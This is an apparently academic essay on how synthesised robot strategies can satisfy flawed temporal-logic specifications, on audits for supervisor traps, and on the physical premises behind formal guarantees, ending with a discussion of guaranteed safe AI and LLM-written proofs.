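A strategy that wins against every environment is guaranteed to satisfy only its formula. If the formula requires less than the engineer wants, the strategy can win the game and leave the job undone. Both of Hofmann and Claßen's example goals have such gaps. The gaps follow from the printed programs and formulas, although the paper does not discuss them and they do no harm in a benchmark.

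### Dishes left on the robot

The dishwasher robot's goal, F G ¬∃x,y. DirtyDish(x, y), requires only that no room contain a dirty dish when the run ends. Suppose both dishes are new and the robot is in the kitchen with an empty tray.

| Action | Dirty dishes in r₁ | Dishes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| addDish(d₁, r₁) | d₁ | none |
| addDish(d₂, r₁) | d₁, d₂ | none |
| goto(r₁) | d₁, d₂ | none |
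| load(d₁, r₁) | d₂ | d₁ |
| load(d₂, r₁) | none | d₁, d₂ |
| goto(kitchen) | none | d₁, d₂ |

The robot unloads only at the start of a round, and it need not start another round after completing this one, so the run may end here with both dishes on the tray. If the dishes had been in different rooms, the robot would have had to unload d₁ before driving to the second room, and only d₂ would have stayed on the tray. A robot that starts a round only when some room has a dirty dish therefore always finishes with its last load on the tray.

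The repaired formula also requires an empty tray:

> F G ¬∃x. (OnRobot(x) ∨ ∃y. DirtyDish(x, y))

A used dish is dirty in a room, on the robot, or unloaded in the kitchen, so the kitchen is the only place left. A winning strategy still exists, but after unloading the last dish, the robot has to make a pointless trip to a room and back before it may stop. Moving the unloading loop to the end of the round removes this trip, except when the robot starts with dishes on its tray.

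### A broken glass in the other box

The warehouse robot's goal is

> F ∀o. In(o, b₁) ⊃ ¬Broken(o) ∧ At(o, s₂)

which means that at some point everything in b₁ is unbroken and on shelf s₂. Both boxes start on s₁. Suppose there is a glass in b₂. The robot takes b₂ without adding bubble wrap, the environment makes it drop the box, and the glass breaks. The robot puts b₂ on s₂, goes back, wraps b₁ and delivers it safely. This run satisfies the goal. The robot could have wrapped b₂ or left it alone, but the formula requires neither.

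The strategy that Hofmann and Claßen's program found probably allows such runs. Their algorithm keeps every action that leads into the winning region, and the strategy for two boxes is about 44 times as large as the one for a single box.

There is another gap if b₁ is empty. The formula is then true before the robot does anything, so b₁ can stay on s₁. A first repair requires the box itself to arrive and protects the contents of both boxes:

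> F (At(b₁, s₂) ∧ ¬∃o. Broken(o))

The contents need no condition of their own, because they move with their box. But the robot can still deliver b₁ and then go back for b₂ without wrapping it. If it drops b₂ and breaks the glass, the formula is still satisfied, because the condition under F held when b₁ arrived. Replacing F with F G fixes this, since the condition must then hold when the run ends. Broken objects stay broken in this theory, so nothing may break at any point in the run. The robot can guarantee this by wrapping b₁, delivering it and leaving b₂ where it is.

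### Kinds of specification error

These examples contain three kinds of error, and the last row of the table adds a mistake in translating an English sentence.

| Error | Formula | Unwanted run that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| omitted requirement | the original dishwasher goal | the robot stops with dishes on its tray |
| vacuous satisfaction | the original warehouse goal, when b₁ is empty | the robot does nothing |
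| goal reached and then undone | F (At(b₁, s₂) ∧ ¬∃o. Broken(o)) | the robot delivers b₁, then breaks a glass in b₂ |
| translation mistake | F (OnRobot(d₁) → At(kitchen)), for "if the robot picks up d₁, it must take it to the kitchen" | the robot picks up d₁ and stays in the room |

The formula in the last row is true at the start if d₁ is not yet on the robot, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The engineer should have written G (OnRobot(d₁) → F At(kitchen)).

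A formula copied from work on infinite runs can also allow the wrong behaviour on finite runs. For example, a robot can satisfy the patrol formula G F At(r₁) by driving to r₁ once and stopping.

The axioms can also make satisfaction vacuous. If a typing error makes the initial axioms contradictory, no world satisfies them, so every strategy vacuously satisfies every specification. Hofmann and Claßen's arena would then have no initial states, and their algorithm would return an empty strategy as a success.

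A formula that requires too much is easier to notice than one that requires too little. For example, "Stay out of r₁ until d₁ lies dirty there" also requires d₁ to appear there. The robot can't ensure this, so synthesis fails and the engineer looks for the reason. A formula that requires too little makes synthesis easier, so there is no failure to investigate.

### An audit of synthesised supervisors

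Assumptions about the environment can contain errors too. Conner and colleagues found one such error, which produced realizable specifications but useless robots. They synthesised supervisors, which choose a robot's next action, for a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that fetches groceries, and a quadcopter that flies through gates. A supervisor activates one capability at a time, such as moving or grabbing, and the environment then returns "completed" or "failure".

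An environment that always reports failure makes most tasks impossible, so the engineer needs a fairness assumption. One version, applied to each capability that can fail, is

> G F (active → X completed)

This assumption is too weak for the river puzzle and the grocery task. In both, the supervisor has to log every failed move before it tries again. Moving is inactive during the logging step, which is enough to satisfy the assumption, so the environment can fail every move and both specifications are unrealizable.

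The natural repair is a flag, "pending", which becomes true when the supervisor activates a capability and stays true until that capability completes:

> G F (pending → X completed)

With the flag, both specifications become realizable. But the supervisor decides whether to try again, and if it stops trying to move after one failure, the flag stays true forever and no completion can follow, because only an active capability can complete. The environment can then no longer satisfy its assumption, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal. The robot that never presses the door button uses the same loophole, but here the engineer creates it while fixing another fault.

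In the grocery task, the robot has to take butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. One synthesised supervisor contains a closed loop of three states in which the robot keeps activating the capability for putting an item down and never moves again, so it can't reach the end of the task. The supervisor has 12 such traps.

Conner and colleagues' audit finds these traps by examining the finished strategy. It first follows every reachable transition to check that each activation has exactly one outcome and that the supervisor never gets stuck. It then groups states that can all reach one another, and reports a trap if a group contains a loop but has no path to a loop that contains the goal. A finished task counts as a loop because it stays finished. Conner and colleagues prove that the audit finds every such trap, and it runs in time linear in the size of the graph it searches.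 Their largest strategy had 677 states.

They also compared a third formulation, which changes the goal instead of assuming anything about success:

> G F (goal ∨ a capability has just failed)

| Task | Assumption without the flag | Assumption with the flag | Failures count towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee machine that can fail | passes the audit | passes the audit | passes the audit |
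| river puzzle | unrealizable | passes the audit | passes the audit |
| groceries | unrealizable | trap | passes the audit |
| groceries behind closed doors | unrealizable | trap | passes the audit |
| quadcopter | passes the audit | trap | passes the audit |

For the basic grocery task, Conner and colleagues ran 44 trials with the flag, pairing each of 22 variable orders with each of two encodings. One encoding has a yes-or-no variable for each capability, and the other gives each capability a number stored in binary. All 44 specifications were realizable, but every resulting strategy contained a trap. The encoding therefore did not cause the fault, although it affected the running time. For the closed-door task, they completed the trials of both assumptions only with the binary encoding.

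Diagram size and solving time did little to indicate that a specification was faulty. In the basic grocery task, the faulty specifications needed a number of diagram nodes within 6% of that for the corresponding specifications in the last column, and took 1.4 to 2 times as long to solve. For the quadcopter, one faulty specification took 9.4 hours to solve and another took 16.6 hours on a faster machine, and both produced traps.

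Conner and colleagues also tried adding a requirement that the supervisor keep retrying. The strategies for the coffee machine and the grocery task did not change, because the requirement, like the goal, no longer applies when the assumption about the environment fails.

The formulation they recommend, in the last column, also allows a robot to satisfy its specification without doing its job. If a capability keeps failing for ever, the formula is true even though the groceries never arrive. The formula guarantees the goal only if the failures eventually stop. A clean audit shows that the goal can be reached from every state, but the supervisor may stay in a loop and never reach it. For the quadcopter, the audited goal also includes ending in failure, so passing the audit means that the flight program can end, possibly by aborting the mission.

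Their check for assumptions that the robot can force the environment to break flagged every specification that produced a trap, but also several that produced sound supervisors. In seven versions of the grocery task, one warning came from an assumption that nobody carries two items at once. The check ignores the supervisor's rule against picking up a second item, so it considered states that the supervisor never reaches. Rewriting the assumption to refer to the next state removed this warning without changing any strategy. Five versions then had no warnings, while the other two still had a separate warning and their traps.

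### Other checks and what they miss

A vacuity test replaces part of a formula to make it harder to satisfy. If the strategy still satisfies the harder version, the replaced part made no difference. In the original warehouse goal, replacing "unbroken and on s₂" with "false" gives a formula that is true only if b₁ is empty at some point. Testing each world separately reveals the problem, because the strategy satisfies this formula in worlds where b₁ starts empty. Testing all worlds together would miss it, because the formula fails wherever b₁ starts with something in it. Neither version of the test can reveal the omission of b₂, since no part of the formula is about b₂.

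Another check removes one requirement at a time and synthesises again. If nothing changes, the requirement is idle. For the dishwasher robot, "end in the kitchen" would be idle because the program already enforces it, and deleting it would be harmless until someone changed the program. The retry requirement that Conner and colleagues added was also idle, but its idleness was a sign of a real fault. They mention related work by Maoz and colleagues that generates scenarios showing what each part of a specification means for the synthesised controller.

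Simulating the strategy can reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. One simulated run of the dishwasher robot would show the dishes on its tray, if the display includes the tray and someone looks at it. The grocery robot's trap is harder to find this way, because it may appear only after a particular sequence of failures.

An engineer can also search directly for a bad run by checking whether any run of the program satisfies both the specification and F ∃o. Broken(o). For the original warehouse goal, the run with the broken glass satisfies both. This check works well for any unwanted event the engineer thinks of.

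Independent review can help with the others. Two people can separately translate the same English sentence into LTLf, and a tool can look for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. This catches many translation mistakes, but if the sentence is "bring everything in b₁ to s₂ unbroken", both people will probably leave out b₂.

### What cheaper proofs change

AI has made it much easier to prove that software satisfies a specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. One such property is that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the work also uncovered bugs that had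 gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

Nobody has to read all those lines. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. But people still have to read the statement being proved. A checker would accept a valid proof that the warehouse robot meets its original goal, even though that goal allows the robot to break the glass in b₂.

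The library project could use much the same requirement for every library, since no program should crash with a memory error. For robots, no comparable standard requirement specifies which boxes matter or where the dishes should end up. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Easier proofs help with part of this work, because an engineer can test many versions of a formula and search for many kinds of unwanted run.

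Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the work that can remain for people. Claude wrote a formal proof of the mathematics behind a system called VEIL, and people had to check the definitions and statements the proof rested on. A mistake there could weaken a theorem without making its proof invalid. In such cases, Claude proved the stronger version that the paper claimed, although the weaker one would have been easier. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool for reviewing the definitions and statements, and recommends building one as early as possible.

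## What does the guarantee establish about a physical robot?

Even when the specification is right, a proof about a strategy is a proof about an action theory. For a robot in a real building, it establishes a conditional:

If the building, the people in it and the robot behave as the action theory describes, and the robot follows the strategy, then every run satisfies the specification.

Synthesis proves the conditional as a whole. Whether the "if" part is true depends on hardware, people and software, and no computation on the model can settle it. For the dishwasher robot with two dishes and two rooms, there are five premises:

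| Premise | What has to be true | An event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| initial facts | the robot starts in the kitchen, and d₁ and d₂ are the only dishes | a guest brings a third dish |
| environment moves | people only leave new dishes in rooms | someone moves d₁ from r₁ to r₂ |
| perception | the robot always knows where every dish is | a monitor hides d₁ from the camera |
| action outcomes | load(d₁, r₁) always puts d₁ on the tray | the gripper drops d₁ |
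| execution | the software performs only actions that the strategy offers | a delayed command sends the robot to the wrong room |

The robot may still end with clean rooms when a premise fails. But if the synthesis tool is correct, every violation of the specification involves at least one failed premise. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each of the five premises fails at some point during the run.

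This bound can be uncomfortably high. Suppose the robot's camera misreads one image in 1,000, independently each time, and the robot relies on 200 images a day. It will then misread at least one image on about 18% of days (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). To reduce the risk, the engineer needs a better camera or a strategy that tolerates misreadings, because checking the same strategy again doesn't change how often the camera is wrong.

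A modeller can weaken a premise by adding to the theory. Hofmann gives the example of a robot that drops an object and cannot pick things up from the floor. The software that controls the arm cannot recover from this, so the high-level program has to take the outcome into account. In the dishwasher theory, "on the floor" would be one more condition for each dish. With ten rooms and ten dishes, this roughly doubles the number of physical arrangements, from about 1.5 trillion to 3.2 trillion, whereas an eleventh dish would multiply it by 13. But if any attempt to load a dish can leave it on the floor for good, and the goal counts the floor as part of the room, no strategy can guarantee clean rooms, so the more accurate theory supports a weaker guarantee.

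### When the robot cannot see everything

Hofmann and Claßen's strategies may depend on everything true in the current world. A dishwasher robot in the kitchen therefore has to know at once when someone leaves a dish in r₂.

If the robot instead sees only the dishes in its own room, no strategy can guarantee the goal as long as one dish is unused. In a run where nobody ever uses d₁, a successful strategy must at some point let the robot rest in the kitchen. But if someone leaves d₁ in r₁ just as the robot reaches the kitchen, the robot sees the same things as before, so it still rests, and the run can end with a dirty dish in r₁. The original guarantee therefore needs a sensor in every room, although no sensor appears in the program or the formula.

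*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* models limits on what the controller can observe by dividing the environment's signals into visible and hidden ones. The controller may use only the visible signals, and it must stop at a point where the specification holds for every possible sequence of hidden values.

The paper illustrates this with a visible signal i, a hidden signal u and an output o, which the controller sets after seeing i. If u is on at the last step, o must have equalled i at some step. If u is off at the last step, i or o must have been on at some step. A controller that could see u would need only one step, setting o equal to i if u is on and switching o on if u is off. A controller that can't see u has to meet both requirements. When i is on, switching o on meets both. When i is off, either value of o meets only one, so the controller switches o on, copies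 i in the next step, and then stops.

To find such controllers, the method uses belief states, which contain every possibility consistent with what the controller has observed. After each step, the method rewrites the specification once for each possible hidden value and joins the results with "and", because the controller has to satisfy the specification whichever value is the actual one.

There can be far more belief states than ordinary states. The eight arrangements in the smallest dishwasher game form 255 non-empty sets, and a domain with 2^F states can have around 2^(2^F) belief states. For an LTLf formula alone, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete with or without hidden signals. An earlier implementation still added a third exponential, which the new method avoids by treating belief states with logically equivalent formulas as the same. On three families of problems designed with hidden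 signals, the new tool was 28 to 127 times as fast as the better of two older tools, with a limit of 90 seconds per problem.

This approach suits signals that the robot cannot see at all, but it works less well for a sensor that is usually right. If any reading may be wrong, a worst-case strategy must also succeed when every reading is wrong, so the sensor doesn't help. The strategy would have to take probabilities into account to make use of a camera that misreads one image in 1,000.

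### Noisy sensing

Belief programs extend Golog with probabilities. They test how strongly the robot believes something, and they allow for noisy actions and sensors. *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for checking such programs.

In one example, a robot starts at position 0 on a line and looks for coffee at position 2. The action "east" moves it one position with probability 0.8 and two positions with probability 0.2, and the robot cannot tell which happened. A second action senses whether the coffee is at the robot's position, and in this example the sensor is always right. The program lets the robot choose between the two actions until it is certain it has reached the coffee. The problem is to find the highest probability of this outcome that the robot can achieve.

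Liu and colleagues work out the answer for up to two steps, and the same reasoning extends it:

| Steps allowed | Best plan | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | east, sense | 0.2 |
| 3 | east, east, sense | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| 4 | east, sense; if the coffee is not there, east, sense | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 |

More steps do not help, because the robot jumps from position 1 to position 3 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and has no action for going back.

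Solving this by hand takes a few lines, but the general algorithm ran out of memory at five steps. It has to compare all conditional plans. If there are n plans for the remaining steps, moving east first can lead into any of them, and sensing first allows a separate choice after each of the two readings. That makes n + n² plans for one more step. Starting from the single plan of doing nothing, the numbers are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and the next would be 3,263,442. A version that merges equivalent plans kept 132 instead of 1,806 at four steps, but it took five and a half minutes instead of half a second. (The headings in the published table appear to have changed places, since the text describes the merging version as the smaller and slower one.)

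The algorithm can refute a claim such as "the probability is at most 0.1" by finding a plan with a higher probability. It cannot confirm a true claim such as "at most 0.9", because a longer plan might exceed 0.9, so it returns "unknown" when it reaches its step limit. No algorithm can decide all such questions, since the problem is closely related to an undecidable one about partially observable Markov decision processes.

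### What happens inside an action

The action theory treats picking up a dish as one indivisible event. On a real robot, picking something up takes time and depends on equipment that the theory leaves out. Hofmann compares two robots that such a theory would describe identically. One has a long arm and conventional wheels, so it must line up carefully with the table before reaching. The other can drive in any direction but must come very close to pick something up. Its camera can also disturb a sensor on the machines it serves, so the robot should keep the camera off when not using it.

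Robot software usually hides such details in a lower layer, which receives the command "pick up" and reports success or failure. But the lower layer has no information about upcoming actions, so it starts the camera only when the command arrives, and the robot has to wait. The problem is worse for an arm that calibrates itself by moving around, because it must do this before the robot drives up to a table, when the lower layer has not yet received the command. Hofmann also argues that nobody can formally guarantee anything about these details while they remain outside the model.

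He therefore describes each component as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. The camera can be off, booting or on. When it starts booting, a clock resets to zero, and the camera may switch to "on" when the clock shows between 4 and 6 seconds. Metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "eventually", connects the components to the robot's actions. In one of Hofmann's examples, the constraints are:

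- driving takes 30 to 45 seconds, and picking takes 15 to 20;
- the robot starts picking as soon as it arrives;
- the camera is off during the drive, except that it may start booting in the last 4 seconds;
- the camera is on throughout the picking.

His solution is this schedule:

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | the robot starts driving |
| 26 | the camera starts booting |
| 30 | the robot arrives, the camera is on, and picking starts |
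| 45 | picking ends |

This works only if the drive takes exactly 30 seconds and the camera boots in exactly 4, the shortest times allowed. The method behind this example takes a fixed sequence of actions and searches for one set of times that satisfies the constraints, so it sets the camera's boot time as well as the timing of the robot's moves. A solution shows that the timing can work out. If the environment decides how long booting takes, no strategy can satisfy these constraints, because the camera may need 6 seconds and has at most 4. The engineer could instead have the robot arrive, start the camera, wait until it is on and then pick. That takes up to 45 + 6 + 20 = 71 seconds and succeeds for all the durations listed.

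Hofmann's other method does assign such choices to the environment. It builds on *Controlling Golog Programs against MTL Constraints* (Hofmann and Schupp, 2022), in which a maintenance program for devices such as the camera runs alongside the main Golog program. Synthesis then selects actions from both programs so that, for instance, the robot never grasps while the camera is off. The programmer can write the main program without mentioning the camera.

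If formulas can add and multiply times, the problem is undecidable even in a domain with finitely many objects. Hofmann and Schupp therefore allow a program only to reset clocks and compare them with fixed numbers. Clock readings of 4.2 and 4.7 seconds then pass the same tests. If 45 is the largest number in any comparison, each clock has 92 ranges to distinguish: the whole numbers from 0 to 45, the gaps between them, and everything above 45. The method also has to record which clock will reach its next whole number first. For three clocks, the usual upper bound for timed automata is about 37 million combinations, not counting the possible states of the dishes.

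Under these restrictions, Hofmann's decidability result covers programs that terminate and involve finitely many objects. The method that searches for a single schedule scales better, but its result depends on cooperative timing.

### From continuous motion to discrete states

A fluent such as At(r₁) replaces the robot's exact position, direction and speed with one fact. In a common method described by Tumova and colleagues, the engineer divides the floor plan into cells according to the properties that matter, such as being in the kitchen, within range of the wifi router, or on an epoxy floor that the robot must avoid. Each cell becomes a state, and an edge connects two cells if the robot can drive from one to the other.

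Such an edge requires the controller to bring the robot into the second cell without touching a third, from any position and speed the robot may have in the first. This is plausible in the survey's example, where the robot can accelerate in every direction. But a robot with ordinary wheels that stands beside a door, facing the wall, may have to back into another cell before it can get through. If the move is possible from only some positions in a cell, the model overstates what the robot can do, and a strategy that wins in the model can fail on the physical robot. The bisimulation proofs for Golog do not rule this out, because they compare situations with merged states, and both already describe the robot in terms of fluents.

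The guarantee also depends on how the model records the robot's motion. Some methods check which cell the robot is in only at fixed intervals. At one metre per second and two checks per second, the robot travels 50 centimetres between checks, so it can cross a strip of epoxy 30 centimetres wide without being detected there. The recorded run then satisfies G ¬epoxy even though the robot drove through epoxy.

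Safety margins reduce such errors, but they also remove options. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide must pass through a 75-centimetre gap between a table and the epoxy, which leaves 7.5 centimetres on each side. The modeller can include the edge through the gap if the robot's position estimate is accurate to 5 centimetres, but must leave it out if the error can reach 10. If there is no other route, the delivery is then unrealizable, even though the robot would usually get through.

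A lower-level controller can justify part of what an edge claims. One tool in the survey is the control barrier function, a number h that is zero or more exactly where the robot is safe. The controller must always be able to choose a motion that satisfies

> rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For example, let h be the distance to the epoxy minus 10 centimetres, and let α(h) be h per second. At 60 centimetres from the epoxy, the robot may approach at up to half a metre per second. At 10 centimetres it may not approach at all, so it never gets closer. This proof has premises of its own, since it assumes that the robot measures the distance correctly and that the motors respond as the equations predict.

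Another approach, described by Tumova and colleagues, is to compute the largest disturbance under which a robot can still meet its specification, rather than assume a limit in advance. This is useful for an underwater robot because the strength of currents is hard to estimate. If the engineer overestimates it, no plan works, but underestimating it may lead to the loss of the robot. The operator can compare the computed limit with the conditions at sea before deciding whether to launch.

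The survey also reports a hardware test in which robots on a flat platform that imitates weightlessness had to move an object by bumping into it. The planner used a simplified model of the collisions and assumed no other disturbances. During execution, the system had to replan and correct its motion to meet the specification.

### Noticing that a premise has failed

A runtime monitor is software that compares the robot's observations with those the model allows. After load(d₁, r₁), the dish should be on the tray and the tray should be heavier. If a scale on the tray shows no change, at least one premise is false, though the monitor may be unable to determine whether the gripper, the scale or the camera is at fault.

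The robot's options now depend on where it has ended up. In the smallest dishwasher game, suppose the dish slips off the tray while the robot is still in r. No action in the theory has this effect, but the result, with the robot and the dirty dish both in r, is one of the eight states, and the strategy's instruction there is to load the dish. From that state, a new guarantee applies to the rest of the run, provided nothing else goes wrong. If the dish slips off in the corridor, the result matches none of these states, and the robot should stop and call someone.

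An unmodelled event can put the robot in a state that it should never reach, which is a reason to store more of the strategy than the model requires. The backward computation provides moves even for such states, whereas an on-the-fly solver may leave the robot without instructions, so that it has to synthesise a new strategy or repair the old one while it is running. Tumova and colleagues point out that there may be no repair that still provably satisfies the specification.

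Monitoring has limits even when the software works perfectly:

- It depends on the sensors. A robot that cannot see r₁ from the kitchen cannot notice an unexpected dish there either.
- It often detects a failure only after the damage. Reporting that a glass has broken does not restore it, so the monitor should watch for earlier signs, such as a weakening grip.
- As with the parcel door, it can detect a broken limit but not a broken fairness assumption.

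### Proofs and field tests

Field tests check all five premises at once, because they use the real camera, the real floor and real visitors. But they need many runs to show that failures are rare. If a robot fails in 1% of runs, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs, which is more than eight years at ten runs a day. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the tests, so it may not apply to another building.

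Exhaustive checking covers every modelled run but provides no evidence about the camera. The experiments of Hofmann and Claßen and of De Giacomo and colleagues measured synthesis time and the size of the games. They did not test robots in buildings, so their success doesn't show how often the guarantee's assumptions hold.

An engineer can combine the two by proving the conditional and testing its premises. Suppose a run includes 20 loading actions, and unmodelled outcomes of loading must spoil no more than 1% of runs. Each load must then have at most a 0.05% probability of going wrong, and showing this takes about 6,000 loads without a failure. Testing 300 complete runs would involve just as many loads, but the robot can perform individual loads on a test bench, without a building or visitors. The results also remain useful when the engineer changes the program and synthesises a new strategy,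 as long as the robot loads dishes under the same conditions. Tests of complete runs would have to start again, because the new strategy produces different runs.

A test can also disprove the theory. If the dish is neither on the tray nor in the room after a single load action, that result contradicts the successor state axioms, and the engineer can add the missing outcome before synthesising the program again.

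### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of AI systems in general on guarantees of this kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Golog synthesis has the same structure, with an action theory as the world model, a temporal formula as the specification and the synthesis algorithm as the verifier.

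The central dispute is whether anyone can write an adequate world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not require a complete one; the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where the system is used. The model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. In the dishwasher example, one rule could allow any dish to fall off the tray at any time, which would cover bumps, slopes and careless visitors without describing them.

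This works best when the specification is narrow. To guarantee that a robot never drives onto the epoxy floor, an engineer needs to model its position, motors and brakes, but not the dishes or most of what visitors do. The robot can also stop whenever it is unsure, so it can still meet the specification when the model allows the environment a wide range of behaviour. A guarantee that the dishes reach the kitchen depends on favourable behaviour from much more of the environment.

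One argument against relying on the guarantee is that the theory may omit effects nobody thought of. The rule about falling dishes does not help if a dish lands in the corridor and the theory has no fluent for a dish being there. The modeller cannot solve this by allowing every possible effect, because a robot cannot guarantee delivery if its dishes may fall any number of times. Any limit on the number of falls is a claim about the real tray that someone has to test.

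The difficulty is greater for an AI system that writes software or advises people, because its effects depend on what people and other programs do with its output, and there is no short list of their possible moves. If the environment model lets them do anything, most useful specifications become unrealizable. Restricting the model requires evidence about human behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a distribution over several world models, so the guarantee does not have to depend on a single one. If the chance of a violation is 0.1% under two models weighted 45% each and 5% under a third weighted 10%, the combined chance is 0.59%. This figure accounts for disagreement among the three models, but not for a danger that all of them leave out.

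Making proofs easier to produce mainly reduces the verifier's work, so it does not settle this dispute. The software libraries for which Claude wrote proofs run on processors, which manufacturers build to follow a written instruction set, so the prover starts with a precise world model. No such specification exists for a kitchen, and even on a controlled test platform, the collision model was too simple for a robot to carry out its plan unchanged. The robot examples therefore support guarantees for narrow properties whose physical assumptions engineers can measure and monitor, but they provide little evidence that anyone can write an adequate world model for an AI system with open-ended tasks.
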